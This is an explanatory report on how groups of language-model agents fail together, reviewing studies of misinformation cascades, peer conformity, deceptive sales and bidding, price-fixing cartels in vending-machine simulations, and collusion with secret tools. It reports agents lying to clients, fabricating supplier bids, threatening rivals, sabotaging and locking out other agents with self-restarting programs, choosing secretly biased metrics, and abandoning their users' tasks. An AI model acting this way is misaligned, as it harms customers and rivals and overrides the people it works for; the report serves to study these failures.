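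In the Bayesian cascade model, agents know that a copied choice carries no new evidence, so their confidence stops rising. The agents here treat copies as new evidence. More careful agents with the same goal would ask where the summary got its information, so this is a hidden flaw in the individual agents. A tester could find it by giving one agent two documents, one copied from the other, and checking whether it counts them as separate evidence.

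A false claim can keep spreading after its source is gone. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent held part of the evidence, and the group had to combine it by talking. Honest groups could recover the facts, but a single deceiver who held a key piece did substantial damage, and honest agents sometimes kept passing on the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence made groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but the groups ended up unsure instead of finding the true one.

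Agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident also acted on a shared false belief. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which draws on published investigations, the agents told one another that somebody or something would judge their work by inspecting their transcripts, and they went to great effort because of it. An automated scorer did exist, but it did not inspect the transcripts. Some agents began signing their messages so that others could verify the sender, but a signature does not show that a message is true. Similar agents may also have formed the same belief separately, so it is hard to say how much of it spread through messages.

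### Believing without repeating

What agents say to each other can be a poor guide to what they have accepted. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) put honest agents in discussions with attackers that argued for a false answer, then asked the honest agents for their answers both privately and in the group. The honest agents had no warning about an attacker and no instructions to check claims.

Without an attacker, only 0.6% of honest agents ended up with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%. Ten agents were not significantly more robust than one, so adding honest agents gave little protection.

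Agents that privately gave the false answer hedged or ignored the false claim in 58% of their turns. Agents that privately kept the true answer openly rejected the claim in only 61.9% of theirs. A monitor that read only the discussion would therefore underestimate how many agents had accepted the claim, and an undecided agent would see less disagreement than there was.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

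In larger populations, an agent usually sees only what its own contacts pass on. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied how four short political posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. Two posts were about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights. These are opinions, so the study covers how messages spread in general, not false claims specifically.

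A few randomly chosen agents share a post at the start. Any agent with a contact that has shared the post then reads it, learns that *m* of the *k* accounts it follows support it, and answers yes or no when asked whether to share it. The instructions describe the agent as a user who tries to maximise engagement. An agent that declines is asked again whenever more of its contacts share the post, but it has no memory of its earlier answers. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

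Baumann and Starnini also put the same question to single agents, 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, with up to 155 contacts. Neither the number nor the proportion of sharing contacts was enough to predict the answer. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The table shows when agents became more likely than not to share.

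| Contacts | Proportion that must have shared | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time if it was the gun-rights post and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the other posts.

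To predict a whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini first allowed for repeated chances. Let *f*(*m*, *k*) be the probability that an agent says yes on a single occasion. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

For example, if an agent shares a claim 10% of the time when one contact has shared it and 40% of the time when two have, the probability that it has shared the claim after both chances is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%.

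The second step follows the post along the network. Take the simple case where every agent has three contacts, a fraction *s* share at the start, and contacts rarely know one another. Let *q* be the probability that a given contact ends up sharing. That contact either started the cascade or responded to its two other contacts, so

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)[2*q*(1 − *q*)*F*(1, 3) + *q*²*F*(2, 3)]

The cascade stops at the smallest solution. When few agents are sharing, the bracket is close to 2*q* × *F*(1, 3), so a tiny seed can grow only if *F*(1, 3) is above one half. Each new sharer of the gun-rights post leads to about 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 more, so the post spreads. For the other posts the figure is at most 0.46, so they die out unless enough agents share them at the start for many agents to see two sharers at once.

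The full calculation, which allows agents to have different numbers of contacts, closely matched the simulations in which a language model made every decision, although two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. In a sparse network, where agents averaged two contacts, the gun-rights post jumped to about 73% of agents from a starting group of 1.6%, while the reach of the other posts grew gradually with the size of the starting group.

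### Why the agent's surroundings matter

The match between prediction and simulation is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and responded only to the post and two numbers, all of which Baumann and Starnini had measured. It is more informative that the predictions failed without the number of contacts.

They first averaged the responses of agents with different numbers of contacts. This worked badly in a network with hubs, where most agents had three to five contacts and a few had over a hundred. The average gave every number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the network but 94% of the average. It predicted that a post would spread across the network even if only a tiny fraction of agents shared it at the start. In the simulations, about 6% to 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network.

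Next, they gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts. In the calculation, the post spread widely through every network from the smallest start if agents responded to the proportion of contacts that had shared it, but hardly spread at all if agents responded to the number.

The errors go in both directions, so a safety margin would not fix them. Averaging made most posts look too contagious, but in the sparse network it failed to predict the gun-rights cascade, underestimating its reach by up to about 50 percentage points. For an agent with one sharer among its three contacts, the average put the chance of sharing at 45%, but the measured figure was 82%.

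Testing one agent can reveal what a population will do, but the test has to show the agent what it would see as a member of that population. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. They could then calculate the spread on any network whose agents have the numbers of contacts they tested, without querying the model again.

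The method has not yet been tested on realistic agents. An agent that remembers earlier posts, knows who shared them or reads their arguments responds to much more than two numbers, and each added factor requires more measurement. The study also used one small model and one set of instructions, which described sharing a post as supporting it and gave agents a reason to share. Agents asked to share only what they had checked might behave quite differently.

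### One liar among four scouts

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether a listener agent could detect false reports. The listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The listener's instructions did not mention that a source might be unreliable.

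The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout. A listener could therefore exclude the liar with a simple rule, by ignoring any scout that two others had contradicted. Anthropic compared the listeners with a policy that trusted everyone and one that knew who was lying. Newer models closed more of the gap between these two policies. When the liar lied often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

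Because the scouts were scripted, the experiment tests how one agent behaves among others. It exposes gullibility that an ordinary single-agent test would miss. Models differed, so the situation alone does not cause the gullibility.

### Facts scattered across a group

Anthropic's other experiment required agents to believe a claim that only one of them made. It used a "hidden profile", a task that the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In this task, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice, while the facts that only individuals know favour the right one.

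Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know three points in favour of candidate A and one in favour of candidate B. Each also knows one further point for B that the others don't. Every agent counts three points for A and two for B, so all four would vote for A before any discussion. Together, however, they know five points for B and three for A. Three of them have to share their extra point before all four can see that B is ahead.

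Human groups are also bad at pooling what their members know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of studies that split information among the members of a group. These groups spent much more time on what everybody knew than on what only one member knew, and they were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on decisions about hiring, investment and buying property, running 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17% to 36% for the other models. Random voting would produce a correct majority 31% of the time, since a two-two tie does not count, so the weakest groups did worse after discussion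 than if they had guessed.

This is unusually clean evidence of a collective failure, because the agents shared a goal, the group had all the facts it needed, and a single agent given those facts could solve the problem. The failure is not structural, since nothing stopped the agents from pooling their facts and a better model mostly did so. The weaker models have a flaw that stays hidden when one agent sees everything, because it does no harm there.

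Discussion could fail because an agent keeps its fact to itself, or because the others hear it and stay with the majority. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) examines the first possibility by asking each agent for a private answer, a public answer and one document to share with the group. As the title indicates, discussion helps less when agents hide their disagreement.

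### More scepticism or more trust?

A rule that helps in one of the two experiments would do harm in the other. If a developer told agents to believe only what a second agent confirms, the scouts' lies would often be filtered out. But the hiring group would discard all four of the extra points for B, because only one agent knows each of them, and would hire A. Telling agents to believe every report would solve the hiring problem, but the listener in the scout experiment would then believe the liar.

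Anthropic argues that simply making a model more sceptical or more trusting cannot fix both failures, though it did not test this by varying how trusting a single model was. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, which suggests that better judgement about whom to believe can improve performance on both.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) provides closer evidence. It tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without explanations, and answered again. The table shows how often each model changed its answer when the peers were unanimous.

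| Model | Gave up a right answer when all peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |

The models that were best at resisting peers who were wrong also learned the least from peers who were right. Gemma tended to keep its own answer, while Qwen followed the group almost regardless of whether it was right, and neither was good at judging which groups to follow.

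Qu and colleagues emphasise a different result, that peers mislead more easily than they correct. Models gave up right answers 15.6% of the time when their peers were divided and 62.9% of the time when their peers were unanimously wrong. They corrected wrong answers 32.7% of the time when their peers were divided and 51.5% of the time when their peers were unanimously right. But in the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. That group already favoured the right answer, so making it unanimous had less to add. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. Both problems make the size of the asymmetry uncertain.

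Wrong peers also made models' existing errors more alike. When a model started with a wrong answer and all its peers agreed on a different wrong one, it switched to theirs 56.8% of the time. Giving peers titles such as "research director" made models more likely to follow them, by about the same amount whether the peers were right or wrong.

Asking the models to reconsider made them less likely to follow their peers, but no better at judging when they should. It cut the rate at which unanimous wrong peers misled them from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also cut the rate at which right peers corrected them from 52.7% to 33.4%. On these figures, reconsidering helps overall only if a right agent meets a wrong consensus at least 0.85 times as often as a wrong agent meets a right one. Among honest agents that are usually right and err independently, right agents would meet a wrong consensus far less often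 than that, so the extra caution would do net harm. Reconsidering might help among agents with shared errors or a persistent liar. Asking the models to reason step by step similarly protected them from unanimous wrong peers but made useful corrections rarer.

These were small, fairly old models, and real peers give reasons. But *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found the same pattern when users, not peers, challenged an agent's answers. A rule that demanded evidence made agents concede less often, whether the users were right or wrong. Claims the agents couldn't check, such as a citation or a credential, swayed them more than forceful wording did. *Correction or Manipulation?* concludes that prompts mainly change how readily an agent gives in, and that an agent probably needs a way to check the claim to tell good corrections from bad ones.

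Agents can also take their peers' conduct as a reason to act, as one did in the Hugging Face incident. Anderson suggests that such influence may have worked because it helped justify what the agents were already doing. These agents may not have been individually well aligned, since the public record does not make clear how much alignment training they had received.

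## Races to the bottom under competition

In a race to the bottom, each competitor gains by lowering a standard, so all of them end up with lower standards and none has a lasting advantage. Honesty and care cost money, so an agent that skips them can win business from one that doesn't. Agents can lower their standards in this way without believing anything false or copying anyone.

Suppose several companies sell contract reviews by AI agents. A careful review costs 12 units to produce and is worth 20 to the client. A quick one costs 10 and is worth only 11, because it misses most of the dangerous clauses. Clients can't tell the two apart until a dispute arises years later, so both sell at the same price, and a quick review earns its seller 2 units more. As quick reviews spread, clients learn that the average review is worth less, and they offer less. Once almost every review is quick, clients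 pay no more than 11, which doesn't cover the cost of a careful review, so the last careful agents leave the market. A careful review sold at 15 would have left the client 5 better off and the seller 3, whereas a quick one leaves them only 1 to share.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* shows how trade in used cars can stop when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, and owners' valuations range evenly from $0 to $2,000. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth $500 to their owners on average and $750 to a buyer, so a buyer would overpay by $250. If the price drops to $750, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car still on sale is worth only about $560 to a buyer. Buyers would overpay at any price, so nobody trades, even though every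 car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. Unlike the car owners in this example, companies can change the quality of their AI agents, so hidden quality also gives a careful company a reason to become careless.

### Learning, choice and selection

Competition can lower standards through three channels:

- **Agents learn it.** An agent that sees which of its messages win may discover that exaggeration works. A test from before it competed then no longer describes it.
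- **Deployers choose it.** A company picks a cheaper or pushier agent, or trains one to win at any cost. The agent may do exactly what the company wants, so the company's own tests find nothing wrong.
- **The market selects it.** Careless agents earn more, so they take on more work and other companies copy them. No agent has to learn anything, and nobody has to intend the result.

Selection can make careless agents common in a market even if they start with a tiny share of the work. Suppose they do 1% of the work, and their business grows 10% faster per round than that of careful agents. The ratio of careless to careful work starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.1 each round, so after *t* rounds it is 1.1^*t*/99. Careless agents do half the work when this ratio reaches 1, at *t* = ln 99/ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds.

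| Round | Careless agents' share of the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 36 | 24% |
| 48 | 49% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

No agent has changed, so retesting each one would give the same results as at the start. After 24 rounds, an observer would still see careful agents doing nine tenths of the work. A smaller advantage only delays the takeover. If careless agents' business grows 1% faster, they need 462 rounds to reach half the market, or about 15 months if a round lasts a day.

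If regulators or angry clients put more than one in eleven careless agents out of business each round, the 10% advantage disappears and careful agents take over instead. Competition raises standards when carelessness hurts the seller, which happens if buyers can check quality before paying, if they discover bad work soon enough to go elsewhere, or if somebody fines sellers for failures. Warranties and reputation systems are meant to create these conditions.

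### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then measured how often they misbehaved. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or article.

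The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, described its thoughts and chose one. The characters saw only the messages, so they couldn't check them against the source.

El and Zou used two training methods. In "rejection fine-tuning", a model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. The researchers then trained it to reproduce the message that most characters had preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. "Text feedback" added training to predict the characters' thoughts about both messages. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items.

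GPT-4o checked each message for misconduct by answering a question about it. In sales pitches, it flagged conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. It labelled a campaign statement or post as disinformation if the text contained a figure missing from the source, so it missed invented facts without numbers. The populism label covered charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be false. In a check against human judgments of 100 examples, GPT-4o did well on most questions but missed 4 of the 10 posts that encouraged harmful behaviour.

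El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% rise in sales means the audience chose the better-selling pitches 56.3% of the time. The increases in misconduct are relative to base rates, which were mostly low, as the table shows.

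| Misconduct and model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Deceptive marketing, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Election disinformation, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Election disinformation, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism, Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populism, Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
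| Social media disinformation, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media disinformation, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harm, Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Encouraging harm, Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The 188.6% increase is also large in absolute terms, from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. The 14.0% increase amounts to about three extra pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and the trained and untrained Llama models scored the same in two of those rounds.

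The headline figures for sales and elections also pair one model's gain with another model's rise in deception or disinformation. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model, Qwen with text feedback. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales produced 5.7% more deceptive marketing, not the headline 14.0%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from a Llama model, while the rise in disinformation comes from a Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points.

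Misconduct rose in nine of the ten rows. The exception is Llama on social media, where training made posts more popular and reduced disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the idea that models trade good conduct for competitive success. They became 40% to 57% more likely to be deceptive but won at most 50.5% of the time, so the deception brought almost no advantage. Further training may simply have made the model follow its instructions less closely. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages could test this explanation, but the experiment didn't include one.

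The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often. On average, deceptive marketing rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change. Encouragement of harm fell slightly.

When human participants compared pitches from Llama before and after text-feedback training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This supports the simulated sales gain, but it doesn't show that the deceptive pitches were the ones that persuaded people.

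The experiment is best read as evidence that a company that trains an agent for approval can get some deception that it never requested and explicitly told the agent to avoid. El and Zou did not simulate the rest of the race, in which rivals respond to one another's lower standards. They did run into one obstacle to such a race when OpenAI's service refused to train a model on their election material, though it accepted the sales and social media material.

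### Bidding for contracts

Agents can also learn from competition by rewriting their own instructions, without any change to the underlying model. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 50 scenarios where two agents bid for a client's contract. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, which compared those statements with the profiles.

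After a session, a bidder reviewed what both sides had said and who had won, drew a lesson and revised its instructions once. When their instructions didn't mention deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of their turns containing deception rose in every model, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

However, these agents were already dishonest before any revision, with at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. Competition therefore amplified a fault that a tester could have found beforehand. The revisions may also have improved the bids in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from lying. With only two bidders for each contract, agents that win less than a tenth of the time have plenty of room to improve.

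Ying and colleagues also guided some revisions towards honesty and others towards deception. Honesty-guided agents could win, and those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But honesty-guided agents still deceived, though in only about 40% of their turns. Those running on Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that revised freely. The paper treats this higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by the paper's own definition, the figure counts deceptive claims.

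The paper's main argument that deception dominates is that it works in more scenarios. When agents applied a strategy from one scenario to nine new ones, deception-guided Gemini and Qwen agents won all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen agents won 67%. Nine scenarios are too few for that difference to support a strong conclusion. A more basic limit is that every scenario ends when the client picks a winner. No client discovers that the winner can't do the job, so lying is never penalized, and a single revision can't show whether deception would remain stable once clients learned to distrust bidders.

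### A market that never states its reward

Standards can fall even when agents receive no feedback. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection without learning. Each market had 20 agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. The agents had no memory and did not know that they earned money or could go bankrupt.

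An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market charged it 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) it produced. Another charged nothing for tokens but fined the agent 500 for each wrong answer. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it. To create the replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the same model rewrite its instructions with some variation, without mentioning money or accuracy.

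| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Fines wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At the start, an average agent lost 209 units a round in the market that charged for tokens and about 215 in the market that charged for errors. Selection pushed the two populations in opposite directions because a model that writes out its working uses more tokens but makes fewer mistakes. By the end, successful instructions included "Silence is mandatory" in the market that charged for tokens and "Double-check your calculations" in the one that charged for errors.

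The third row shows runs without selection, in which Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. Accuracy appeared to rise, but with ten runs the change wasn't statistically significant. If the rewriting does favour longer and more careful instructions, selection for low token use overcame that tendency. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from the same founder.

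This follows the race model, except that rewriting also produced new variants for the market to select. No agent lied, schemed or pursued a goal of its own, and the underlying model didn't change. Testing only the original agents would have missed the decline, which was obvious by the last generation. In the market with fines, competition raised standards because agents had to pay for their errors.

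The result depends on a customer who keeps paying full price for wrong arithmetic. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents are less likely to succeed when someone checks the work. But most companies pay for tokens, and many don't check every answer.

### Vending-Bench Arena

In more realistic markets, agents deal with one another directly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, usually four agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a year. They start with $500, buy stock, set prices, email one another and compete for profit.

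*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents in 20 runs of a commerce simulation with 13 models. A language model checked the emails for threats, manipulation, price-fixing proposals and false claims, and a program compared factual claims with the simulation's records. The study classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Every run contained misaligned emails, and false claims were more common than collusion. Judges from two other model families gave similar results.

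The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited such conduct, but they could still put pressure on the agents. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, quotes Arena instructions that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, enough to raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The odds were higher by a similar factor when stock was low. These associations don't prove a cause, but they fit a race in which agents respond to rivals and to scarcity. Models that earned more when they ran a business alone were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, so skill at business didn't require dishonesty.

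Training seems to matter a great deal. According to Anderson, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour mostly disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by the model but says it still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors.

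Opus 4.8 also performed worse in the Arena. Dishonesty may have been profitable, or the missing training may have taught useful business skills along with the misconduct. Either way, a developer that wants high scores has a reason to restore that training. The improvement in conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how a later Claude model invented a competing quote to bargain with a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a newer test, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

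Opus 4.8 behaved much better than other models in the same simulation, so the market's incentives alone can't explain the misconduct. It is therefore largely a flaw in individual models, and tests without rivals or suppliers to deceive could easily miss it. But developers also compete with one another. If customers reward profit and can't see how an agent earns it, that competition could keep leading developers to train models with the same flaw.

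### When the least harmful agents win

Misconduct isn't always rewarded. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had agents choose internet memes about real events and post them in online communities to earn "karma", a score based on votes. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs, mocked disabled people or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact.

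Ten agents running on different models competed in a tournament. The three that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two that made the most finished in the bottom two.

| Place | Model | Harmful choices | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 21.7% | 74,309 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 71,752 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 68,781 |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 50.0% | 54,465 |
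| 9 | Gemma 3 12B | 87.5% | 39,939 |
| 10 | Gemma 3 27B | 91.7% | 32,465 |

The winners were also among the most capable models, so restraint may not be why they won. To separate the two, Sakib and colleagues calculated what each agent would have earned if each of its harmful choices had instead brought the agent's average result from high-quality humour. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more. This calculation probably overstates how much harmful choices reduced earnings, since an agent that avoided them would sometimes have picked a dull meme instead of a funny one.

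The simulation's rules made harmful memes a worse choice than harmless ones. Harmful memes usually had the highest potential score in a sympathetic community, but moderators removed 30% of them, and the researchers calculated that their expected score was lower in every event. The agents knew from their instructions that harmful memes might be removed, but not how often. An agent that cared only about karma and judged the odds correctly would have avoided them. In Ying and colleagues' bidding contest, by contrast, a bidder could win a contract by lying and was never penalized for it.

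Agents kept choosing harmful memes even though the market's incentives favoured better behaviour than their own expectations did. When agents were tested separately and told that they had to reach a financial target to survive, harmful choices rose in all ten models, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The agents made these choices from the first round, before they had seen which choices made money. They also became less open about them. GPT-5.1 mentioned a concern about harm or risk before all of its harmful choices in the normal condition, but before only 43% under the survival threat. These flaws appeared in single agents without rivals.

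Agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after having a post removed and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues also argue from this gap that punishment failed to deter the agents, but it may largely reflect which agents were caught rather than how they reacted, because agents that choose harmful memes most often also tend to have the most posts removed. The tournament also didn't replace losing agents. If it had copied successful ones, as Pilgrim and colleagues' market does, the less harmful agents might have taken over even if no agent had learned from its mistakes.

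*CoffeeBench* (2026) provides a second case in which an agent refused to cheat and still did well. In its simulation, six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate its reported revenue or profit. Such trades need a partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The two models still earned far more than the others. An honest trading partner can therefore block misconduct that requires its cooperation, though an honest rival can't stop a bidder from lying to its client.

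### Three agents and one server

Agents can race to abandon norms even when no money is at stake. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to port the same server, each to a different programming language, so at most one could finish the job as instructed. Each agent first noticed the others through unexplained changes to its own work.

All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals', which seemed to confirm each other's suspicions. They then automated the sabotage with programs that kept undoing the others' work and restarted when stopped. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out of the system, and in other runs all but one gave up.

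Anthropic ran the experiment described earlier 120 times per model. Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce, while agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually did not. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Even so, in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access and negotiated.

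The truces came when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left messages explaining the problem, apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. The older models had the same means of communication, so their failure to stop fighting looks like a hidden flaw in the individual models. But the tasks themselves conflicted, so even perfectly considerate agents could not have completed all three.

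Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest over which version of the server ran best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for metrics that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. It won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them. The contest stopped the sabotage, but no user had agreed to let it decide which user's instructions the agents would follow.

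## What prevents collective failure, and what it costs

People who want to prevent a collective failure can change the agents, what they see of one another, or the rules they act under. In the safety-check example, developers could train agents to give more weight to other clients' interests, or the clients could agree to pay for each published check. Researchers have tried all three kinds of remedy on language-model agents. Most of the remedies helped in some settings and did nothing or caused harm in others, usually depending on why the group was failing.

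### When cooperation means a cartel

Making agents more cooperative does not always benefit people outside the group. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers fixed prices when they had a private channel and matched each other's prices when they had none. One seller had argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

A short calculation shows why the sellers didn't need to talk. Suppose four sellers buy the same product at 10 and sell it to 100 customers, who go to the cheapest seller and will pay up to 16. If the sellers meet only once, each gains by undercutting the others, and the price falls to about 10. If they meet every round and all charge 16, each sells to 25 customers and earns 25 × 6 = 150 per round. A seller that undercuts slightly takes all 100 customers and earns almost 600, but only once if the others then sell at 10 in every later round. With a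 discount factor of *γ*, keeping the price high is worth 150/(1 − *γ*), which exceeds 600 when *γ* is above 0.75. For eight sellers, the threshold is 0.875.

A public price list is enough to support this arrangement, because it reveals every price cut. Patience, which helps self-interested users preserve a shared pool, here helps sellers keep prices high. Customers pay 600 more per round than they would under competition. Training the sellers to care about one another would strengthen the cartel. To protect customers, the agents would have to care about them too or follow a norm against collusion. Such a norm is easier to write for explicit agreements than for price matching, because sellers also have innocent reasons to look at their rivals' prices.

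Simple programs set collusive prices before language models did. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing price-fixing among simulated firms, describes earlier work in which programs that learned by trial and error reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported collusive pricing by language-model agents two years before Anthropic's experiment. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, still joined price cartels in the vending-machine simulation, although it did not deceive anyone there.

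### Agents that refuse to collude

An agent that refuses to join can stop a cartel if the others need its consent. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would refuse. Four agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which they gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The researchers offered one agent a private channel or hints, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

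Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, so only 3% of its attempts produced an alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1, and 97% of its attempts succeeded. One refusing agent therefore protects the others only if the colluders happen to ask it. In real markets, colluders could ask someone else after a refusal, which the experiment did not allow.

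In games between four small models, alliances gained at the other players' expense. The instruction to maximise points explains only some of the acceptances. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time but still always accepted the private channel, and the eight open-weight models did not change their answers.

The refusals also depended on wording. When the offer left out the statement that the tool was unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. An agent may have no reason to suspect a tool described in neutral terms, so accepting one is not necessarily a fault. But people who set up a cartel are unlikely to label it unfair, so a developer learns little from a test that includes such a label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused two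 fair tools that were open to every player, which suggests it was cautious about extra tools in general rather than about cheating.

### What agents see of one another

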